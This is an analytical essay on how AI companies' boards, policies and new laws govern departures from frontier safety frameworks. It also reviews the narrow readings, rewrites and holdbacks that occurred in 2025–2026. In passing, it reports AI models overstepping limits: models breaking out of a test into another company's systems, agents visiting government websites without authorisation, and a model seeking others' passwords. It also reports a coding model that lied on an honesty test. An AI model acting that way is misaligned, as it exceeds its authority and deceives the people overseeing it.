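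A review might have been useful, because outside experts had already found a problem in the previous report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the report's section on automated research with access to some non-public material. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. This does not show that the model was dangerous, but directors would want to know that outside experts had rejected the reasoning, and the policy does not oblige the company to answer them.

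The prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public lists two members of the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. They are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Boeing's equivalent committee must have at least three members. Narasimhan has relevant experience from years of getting new medicines past regulators. But the scaling policy gives its powers to the board as a whole and does not mention the committee, so it does not guarantee that a disputed departure will go to the committee first.

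The Trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of the directors. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the Trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects three directors outright and other shareholders elect three. The Trust's majority therefore depends on a seventh director, who could break ties. The Trust nominates this director, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must consent. The seven founders have 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and thezvi reads the prospectus as letting them overrule the Trust if employees join them.

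This structure protects Anthropic's leaders from shareholders who want faster releases. It offers much less protection if the founders want to go faster. The trustees could replace three directors, but they would have to know there was a problem, and much of what they know about risk comes from the company's briefings.

### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model and recommends safeguards. It can recommend release, stronger protections or delay, but leadership makes the final decision, AI News reported. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, "leadership" means the chief executive or someone he designates, who also accepts any residual risk. The group also reviews proposed changes to the framework, and leadership decides whether to adopt them.

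The advisers thus have the weakest of the four powers that safety staff can hold, although OpenAI must document their reasoning. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions.

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised so that a non-profit foundation controlled a new public benefit corporation, which runs the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, set conditions for not opposing the plan. The safety committee had to remain a committee of the foundation's board. Its chair (Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University) could not be a director of the corporation but could attend its board meetings as an observer. The committee could require safeguards or halt a release even if the model was within the company's own risk thresholds.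 On safety questions, the corporation's directors had to consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

These terms are stronger than anything in Boeing's committee charter because they let the OpenAI committee stop a product. They are also harder to abandon than a company policy because two public officials hold a written promise that they can enforce. But a release goes ahead unless the committee intervenes, and members who are busy, unsure or badly briefed may not do so. By contrast, when Anthropic's board has to approve a risk report, the plan should stop if the board doesn't vote.

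OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge that it is doing so, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. The public acknowledgment is the most useful condition because outsiders can check whether OpenAI has met it.

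OpenAI may soon change these rules. In August 2026, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, the company said it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other large developers say less about who decides. The table compares the two companies above with Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company). The entries for those three come from frameworks published in 2025, and companies revise these documents often.

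| Company | Who decides | Who is told | Must the board approve? | Can rivals' conduct loosen the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, afterwards | Only if marginal risk plays a major role, or to change the policy | Yes. Its strictest promises depend on what rivals do. |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or his delegate, on the advisory group's recommendation | The board's safety committee | No, but it can reverse the decision | Yes, on stated conditions |
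| Google DeepMind | Internal safety and compliance councils | Governments, if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public | No | Yes. Its adoption of safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. |
| Meta | A leadership team, after specialists review the residual risk | Nobody named outside management | No | In effect. It asks whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. |
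| xAI | "Risk owners" for particular risks, with no final decision-maker named | Authorities, if a threat is imminent | No | No clause like OpenAI's |

A competitor's release can loosen Meta's rule without any change to its text, even though the rule has no clause about competitors. The threshold depends on whether a model uniquely enables a harm. If a competitor has already released a model that can help with a weapon, a second model with the same ability no longer meets that threshold.

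Directors may be well informed even where the column on boards is blank. Alphabet's board, for example, may hear a good deal about Google DeepMind's models. But the published rules do not entitle the directors to this information, so a chief executive could keep quiet about a departure without breaking those rules.

### What the law now adds

Until recently a company could ignore its own framework without breaking any law made for AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, changed this for companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable models, who can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code. xAI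 signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the framework | The company must publish a framework and comply with it. | Much the same | Signatories must carry out their framework and record any failure to follow it, with reasons. |
| Changing it | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Much the same | Send the update to the EU's AI Office within five working days, with reasons |
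| The board's part | No duty to approve departures. Directors see internal whistleblowers' reports at least quarterly. | No duty to approve departures | A board committee or another independent body must oversee risk management. |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff responsible for managing the gravest risks, and requires an anonymous channel | No protection of its own | Signatories must not retaliate, and must tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year. |
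| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | For breaching the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law makes it illegal for a company to openly refuse to follow its published framework, but it barely restricts changes to the framework. The company only has to publish a justification within a month, and no official has to approve the change. This approach resembles Britain's "comply or explain" rule for corporate governance and has the same weakness, because a company can give a bland explanation.

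The American penalties are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, so it took in $1 million about every eight minutes. A European penalty of three percent of its revenue for the year to September would be about $1 billion, enough to concern any board. But that penalty is for breaching the AI Act, and a company that departs from its framework may be able to argue that it complied with the Act in another way.

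SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if their work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who discovers a problem may not be covered. Covered employees are protected when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. New York's general labour law gives most employees similar protection for reporting dangers to public health or safety.

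### Why companies keep two frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document for regulators alongside their voluntary framework. Anthropic's is the Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI released its version in May 2026 and has described the older *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

The companies give practical reasons for keeping their voluntary policies separate from their legal obligations. Laws define catastrophe in their own ways. SB 53, for instance, covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Anthropic's voluntary policy focuses on larger dangers, such as threats to human existence, and the company does not want to expand it to cover every legal obligation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's voluntary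 framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the computing-power thresholds that trigger the laws.

Separate documents also have a legal advantage, whether or not the companies sought it. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law. If Anthropic put every voluntary promise into that framework, each one would become a legal duty. If it puts them in a separate document instead, it can depart from them with less risk of a penalty.

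Keeping the voluntary framework separate from the legal one may be good for safety if it lets companies promise more than the law demands. Lawyers who feared a fine for every missed target would probably cut the targets. The drawback is that the public may think the law enforces the better-known voluntary framework, when it mainly enforces the legal one. The separation is incomplete, because OpenAI's legal framework draws on parts of the voluntary one and SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. No court has yet decided how far a company can depart from a voluntary framework before its public statements about safety become misleading.

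A board should have a list of the promises that appear only in the voluntary document, because a compliance department will naturally focus on the one required by law.

### How good are the frameworks?

In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting each other's practices. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, set clear thresholds for pausing development, or searched systematically for unknown risks.

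The researchers chose the criteria and scored documents rather than conduct, so a company would score well on a good framework it ignored and badly on a vague one, however careful its staff. The scores also predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy. Still, the missing risk tolerance is a serious gap for directors. A refinery's board can dispute its managers' estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion, but Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" gives directors little idea whether the risk has doubled or grown tenfold.

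Even with better documents, a board would not learn of departures that nobody reports. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposed that AI developers use internal auditors, who are employees that check whether a company's controls work and report directly to the board, usually through a committee. Banks and most large listed companies have them. Schuett argued that internal auditors could find safety practices that exist only on paper, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and receive whistleblowers' complaints.

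Anthropic disclosed a failure in August 2026 that illustrates the case for auditors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the exchanges ran without the filters for eleven months. The traffic was labeled as internal, according to thezvi. Nobody seems to have decided to depart from the rule, so the Responsible Scaling Officer had no request to refuse. An auditor who tested a sample of each type of traffic every month could have found the gap within weeks.

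Schuett also acknowledged that auditors slow people down, that senior managers can capture them, and that they are only as good as their ability to recognise bad practices. The last problem is especially serious in AI, where few people understand the models well and most who do work for the developers. But an auditor can check whether a filter is on without understanding the model, so it would be sensible to start with such checks.

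### Does the duty of oversight reach AI safety?

Delaware's duty of oversight arguably already requires directors of AI companies to monitor safety. Blue Bell made only ice cream, and the court treated food safety as central to its business. Anthropic makes little besides AI models and publicly warns that they could cause a catastrophe, so its directors would struggle to argue that safety is peripheral to its business.

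SB 53 strengthens the argument because Delaware judges take warnings of illegality much more seriously than warnings of business risk. Before 2026, departing from a safety framework was usually a lawful business risk. Now a company that breaks the framework it published under SB 53 breaks the law, and directors who knowingly allow this could be acting in bad faith.

The argument is weaker against a board that has a reporting system, and Anthropic and OpenAI both have one. It also does not cover promises that appear only in the voluntary framework. Directors can approve a weaker framework before the company departs from the old one, so there may be no violation for them to ignore. And because directors owe the duty to the company, shareholders have nothing to recover if a departure endangers the public but makes money. If the departure led to a catastrophe, the company might have little left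 to protect.

Someone must also be willing and able to sue. Private AI companies have few shareholders, and most invested knowing the risks. Anthropic's share offering will create many more potential plaintiffs. The argument also depends on where a company is incorporated. xAI belongs to SpaceX, a Texas corporation, so Delaware's cases do not bind its directors.

The quarterly whistleblower reports that SB 53 requires may matter more than any of this. In the door-plug case, Boeing's directors won partly because the shareholders could not show that particular warnings had reached the board. If a safety researcher reports through the internal channel that her company is breaking its published framework, the law requires the company to give her report to the directors within about three months. The directors would then have a specific, written, dated warning of illegality.

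## What have AI companies done when their own rules stood in the way?

Outsiders can sometimes spot a departure from a safety framework without a whistleblower, by comparing a company's published rules with the models it releases. They have found three cases since 2025 in which a company appears to have interpreted its own rule narrowly. Anthropic has also twice relaxed a rule it would have struggled to meet. But OpenAI and Anthropic have also both held models back, somewhat to their own disadvantage.

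### Three narrow readings

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent breaches of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the group, describes all three cases.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it had classed as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

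OpenAI said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods. It had no robust way to measure that ability. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler and thezvi both thought the wording was clear. OpenAI's version makes some sense as policy, since a model that soon loses track of its task can do less damage on its own. But a company that cannot measure the ability can always say that no model has it. A more cautious company would have assumed that the model had the ability until tests showed otherwise.

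On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had run further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

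A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this model all along, which would mean that people used an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The inference is plausible but unproven, and the further evaluations may have been thorough. Google had promised to test for danger whenever performance rose, and more than doubling a score on reasoning puzzles is hard to describe as immaterial, even though it does not show that a model is more dangerous.

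xAI's rule was the most precise. In August 2025, six months after a deadline it had accepted at an international summit in Seoul, it published a full framework. Under one clause, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a model that carries out tasks than with one that only talks. A programmer also needs to know whether a coding model really ran the tests it says it ran. If xAI wanted to exempt coding models, it could have written the exemption into the framework it had published the week before.

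Gallagher's account does not mention directors in any of the three cases, and none of the companies' frameworks required the board's approval.

### Anthropic's own list of shortfalls

Anthropic has disclosed some departures that outsiders would probably never have found. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic listed four:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
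- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of how well models work alone, without updating the policy, which one reading of an ambiguous passage required.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it try several times, so they might have understated what the model could do.
- In one area, it had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin in the policy, which was equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale.

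Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It gave the rule, the shortfall and the remedy in each case, which is more than General Motors' engineers wrote down about the ignition switch. But one of the remedies was to extend the testing interval from three months to six. A refinery that tested a valve three days late and then doubled the interval would be expected to justify the change. Anthropic's reason was that rushing makes tests worse, which may well be right, though a model can improve a great deal in six months. The list also doesn't prove that there were no larger shortfalls, since a company finds it easier to admit to a three-day delay than to something serious.

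### The insider footnote

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In early May 2025, the only insiders the standard did not have to protect against were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a foreign state. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 14 May, extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. Later that month, it activated the ASL-3 protections for the first time.

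Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that employees disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required that even a technically skilled colleague with authorised access be unable to steal the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others had a lower bar in mind, which he thinks the company probably cleared comfortably.

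The new footnote therefore settled the disagreement in favour of the reading that was easier to meet, just before the standard came into force. Anthropic published and logged the change, which was more open than an engineer quietly deciding what "each valve" means. But skilled employees are among the people best placed to steal a model, and it is odd to use a footnote to drop the requirement to guard against them. Anthropic's notice of the revision does not mention the board, which now has to approve such changes.

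### The case for dropping the promise to pause

Before 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, issued on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had pushed for it since February 2025.

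Karnofsky had seen Anthropic's old policy work well for the ASL-3 standard. Building the required weapons filters took cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he believes the company would not have managed it without a published goal that leaders supported. For the next level, the policy seemed to require protection against hackers working for governments, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, that calls its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no way to comply in time except to pause development, potentially for years, or to slow it almost as much. He argues that staff who face an impossible target either try plans that are unlikely to work or carry on as before and hope the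 deadline never comes.

The old policy also put pressure on the people who measured the risk. If they declared that a model had crossed a threshold, they might stop the company's main business. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked dangerous abilities, though he does not believe they made unreasonable calls. This is probably his best argument, because every other rule in a safety framework depends on honest measurement. GM's engineers faced a milder version of this pressure, because calling the stalling a safety defect would have triggered a five-day deadline.

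A pause might not have persuaded anyone else to act, either. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time unable to show either. A company that paused during that time would be warning of a danger it could not demonstrate, and he thinks people would dismiss it as deluded.

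If one company stopped, its rivals would keep going. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would welcome a rival's pause, so he rejects the common view that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma and would all hold back if they could trust each other. He adds that a company in the lead is better placed to propose a slowdown.

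Finally, he wanted to make the change before a particular model was waiting for approval. If Anthropic had waited to drop the promise until it became inconvenient, other companies would have learned that such promises last only while they are easy to keep.

In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes risk reports and a list of goals that it considers ambitious but achievable. There is some early evidence that such goals work. One was to build an internal method of finding ways around the weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic rated its chances of success as moderate and set a target date of 1 January 2027. It finished on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. However, Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had met it, and during the same year it was also running contractors'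 chats without those filters.

### The case against

Many critics regard the change as a broken promise. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding more than a dozen times. Another believed that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he has seen few specifics about who promised what, and he points out that the policy always allowed for changes and had a clause about reckless competitors. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee whom the first commenter quoted, said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly when the company would pause, not that the company couldn't change the policy.

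That defence is accurate, but if a company can withdraw a promise as soon as keeping it looks unwise, outsiders learn little from the promise beyond what the company currently thinks is wise. The original clause about competitors also applied only in an "extreme emergency", so readers had good reason to think that ordinary competition would not trigger it.

Another objection uses Karnofsky's best argument against him. If Anthropic cannot trust its staff to measure dangerous abilities honestly when a pause depends on the result, voluntary self-governance has arguably failed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi attributes this point to another commentator and agrees with it, though he calls the failure a graceful one. The obvious remedy would have been to keep the pause and let somebody else do the measuring. Karnofsky replies that suitable reviewers are scarce. Anthropic's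 employees have many friends in the small AI safety field and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the work. Anthropic would also find it hard to answer a careless or unfair reviewer in public without revealing secrets. These difficulties are real, but they are reasons to start building up independent reviewers early. Anthropic has run pilots, but its policy does not yet require a full review of its current models.

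thezvi also complains that nothing in version 3.0 stands between a finished model and its release. He worries that a company which no longer plans for a pause will lose the practical ability to carry one out. Customers' contracts, staff and computing budgets would all assume that the next model arrives on time.

Some critics distrust Anthropic's motives for the change. Futurism noted that the Pentagon was threatening to end a $200 million contract with the company at about the same time. But Karnofsky had already been arguing for the rewrite for a year, so the dispute is a poor explanation. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that Anthropic's leaders stood to become very rich when the company sold shares. That is true of almost anyone senior enough to write such a policy, which is a good reason for people without shares, such as the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to examine the justification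 closely.

Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked version 3.0 at first and then warmed to it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They think the company could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept the wording and used the clause about competitors, or dropped the promise and explained why, and they prefer the last option. They like the risk reports, which cover models that the company uses only internally. But they fear that other companies will drop their own promises without publishing similar reports, and they think Anthropic is obliged, by its own reasoning, to campaign harder for regulation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has since moved in that direction, arguing publicly in June 2026 that governments should have the power to block the release of a model.

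Anthropic was probably right to give up a promise it did not expect to keep, but it could have replaced that promise with a smaller one that it could keep. For example, it could have promised to stop for thirty days whenever a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, and to resume only after the directors had voted. A month's delay would not have let a competitor take over the industry, and the staff measuring the risk would have had much less reason to fear finding that a model had crossed the threshold. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Karnofsky's essay reports what the directors thought of the change or whether they considered such a compromise.

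### Models that companies held back

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it then found preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, at which its framework requires safeguards even during development.

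On 18 August OpenAI announced a slowdown, which Heath (2026) covered for TIME in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves through trial and reward, on the newest models it meant to deploy. Some of that work had resumed, but its largest planned run remained on hold. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), in the Chinese outlet Yicai, adds that OpenAI wanted its new monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The company estimated that the monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

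Six months earlier, Karnofsky had written that he did not expect any leading AI company to slow down significantly on its own because of a policy of this kind. A two-week slowdown may not count as significant, but OpenAI acted on a written threshold, to its own disadvantage, with only preliminary evidence that a model had reached it.

In late September OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models again, after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions. Some had visited government websites without authorisation. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

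The following Monday, 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. For example, if a user asks for an update to a locked spreadsheet, a lazy model gives up, while a persistent one may look for somebody else's password. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but it overstepped more than OpenAI would accept.

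The decision resembles a safety officer's veto, but it is unclear who made it. Beaumont reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, and Jain gave the explanation. Neither he nor CBS News mentions directors. The board's safety committee would not have needed to step in if management had already decided to hold the model back. It is also unclear which rule the model failed. Jain referred to a high bar for safety and alignment, not to a threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*. Outsiders have not seen that bar, so they cannot check a model against it.

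Anthropic has held models back as well. In a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had criticised the company, Amodei listed choices that had cost it money (reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Anthropic had its first Mythos models in February 2026, the month it dropped the promise to pause, but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks this delay probably used up much of a several-month lead. The weapons filters also block so much harmless biology that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

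On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, from November to January, which he described as a precaution rather than a response to a particular danger (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Some launches had already slipped because the safeguards against misuse were too weak, and more than 100 additional technical employees were moving to safety work, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*.

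Nothing in these reports suggests that the policy required the pause. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it did so in November. Karnofsky's supporters can fairly say that dropping the promise did not make the company reckless, but if pausing is left to the chief executive's discretion, he can also end a pause whenever he likes. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Amodei wrote that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he did not say who else at the company could make that judgment.

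### What outsiders cannot see

AI companies seem to prefer the two forms of departure that a board is least likely to notice. None of the companies discussed here openly refused to follow its own framework, perhaps because a company that dislikes its own rule can change it. Waivers do exist. Karnofsky mentions that Anthropic decides on customers' requests for exemptions from its filters, and a vaccine laboratory might reasonably want such an exemption. But outsiders don't know how many Anthropic has granted, so they can't tell whether exceptions are becoming normal, as burned O-rings came to be considered normal on the space shuttle.

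The table lists what an outsider would need in order to check each company's explanation.

| Episode | What the company did | Who explained it | What an outsider would need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Narrow reading | OpenAI, in its safety report | A reliable test of long-range autonomy, which OpenAI did not have |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Narrow reading | A spokesperson | Which model it ran on, and the dates and results of the further evaluations |
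| Grok Code Fast 1 | Narrow reading | xAI | Evidence that xAI meant to exempt coding models before it tested this one |
| Insider footnote | Rewriting | Anthropic, in its change log | Whether its security would have met the old wording |
| Version 3.0 | Rewriting | Karnofsky and Kaplan | Drafts of risk assessments written under the old policy |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Kept to its standard | Jain | The pass mark and the model's results |

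Even a decision to hold back can be hard to interpret. 刘 reports that some people online wondered whether "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. OpenAI was also short of computing power. In September it stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Neither the speculation nor the shortage shows that the safety reasons were false, and OpenAI had strong reasons to hurry because investors were disappointed with its growth. Directors could settle the matter by reading the test results, which the public cannot do.

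Reports to the board can influence decisions even if directors never object to them. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky says that when colleagues later wanted to loosen the filters, somebody often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next report. The reporting requirement doesn't discourage a narrow reading of the rules if nobody has to explain that reading to the directors.

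### When does a rival's conduct justify a lower standard?

A refinery could argue, like an AI company, that if it shuts down to test its valves, its customers may buy from a more dangerous refinery that runs harder to meet the demand. Few people would accept this as a reason to skip the tests, because the effect is small and a regulator can inspect both plants. In AI, the effect might be large and no regulator yet makes every developer meet the same standard, so the argument deserves a proper test.

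Suppose a careful company is four months ahead of a careless rival. The company's next model has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster as it stands, and 0.5 percent with a further safeguard. If the safeguard takes two months, the company can add it and still be ahead, so it has no competitive reason to skip the work. If the safeguard takes eight months, the rival will lead for the last four. Waiting then makes the world more dangerous only if the rival's lead adds more than 1.5 percentage points of risk. If there is only an even chance that the rival will take the lead, that lead would have to add more than 3 points.

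The numbers are invented, but they show that a company has to believe the delay would be longer than its lead, a rival is clearly less careful, and being ahead would let it make the whole industry safer. Amodei believes the last of these. He argues that Anthropic can raise other companies' standards much more effectively from the frontier than from behind. Other companies adopted frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, which gives his argument some support, but they could also follow Anthropic if it lowered its standards.

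Karnofsky's argument passes this test fairly well for the safeguards he was worried about, which might have taken years. It does not justify the three narrow readings. Google needed only a week to publish safety documentation for its next model. xAI could have spent a few days writing an exemption and defending it. A delay that short does not endanger a company's lead, so the race is not a good reason to avoid it.

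The argument is also weaker for security than for other safeguards, because if thieves steal the leading model, the careful company loses its lead anyway and cannot choose who gets the model. Version 3.0 nevertheless moved protection against theft by the most capable states from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. The best defence of that decision is that such protection would slow the company's research almost to a halt. Directors could ask an outside expert to check that claim.

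Events in 2026 have made it less clear how rivals respond when one company slows down. In February the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Since then OpenAI has slowed down alone, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that month, Altman endorsed the idea, and Anthropic announced its own delay in November. Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, though Amodei had warned of "costly delays".

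This evidence covers only pauses of a few weeks by leading companies, and investors might react very differently to a year-long pause. Anthropic had also kept releasing models through the autumn. Others in the industry want no slowdown, and some of them argue that restrictions would let China overtake the United States. Karnofsky may therefore still be right about long pauses, though he was too pessimistic about short ones.

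A board that accepts the competition argument should ask for a departure record, as it would for any other departure. The record should include the rival's name and estimates, in months, of the company's lead and the delay. If the company lowered a safeguard because a competitor lacked it, permission to do so should end when the competitor adopts it.
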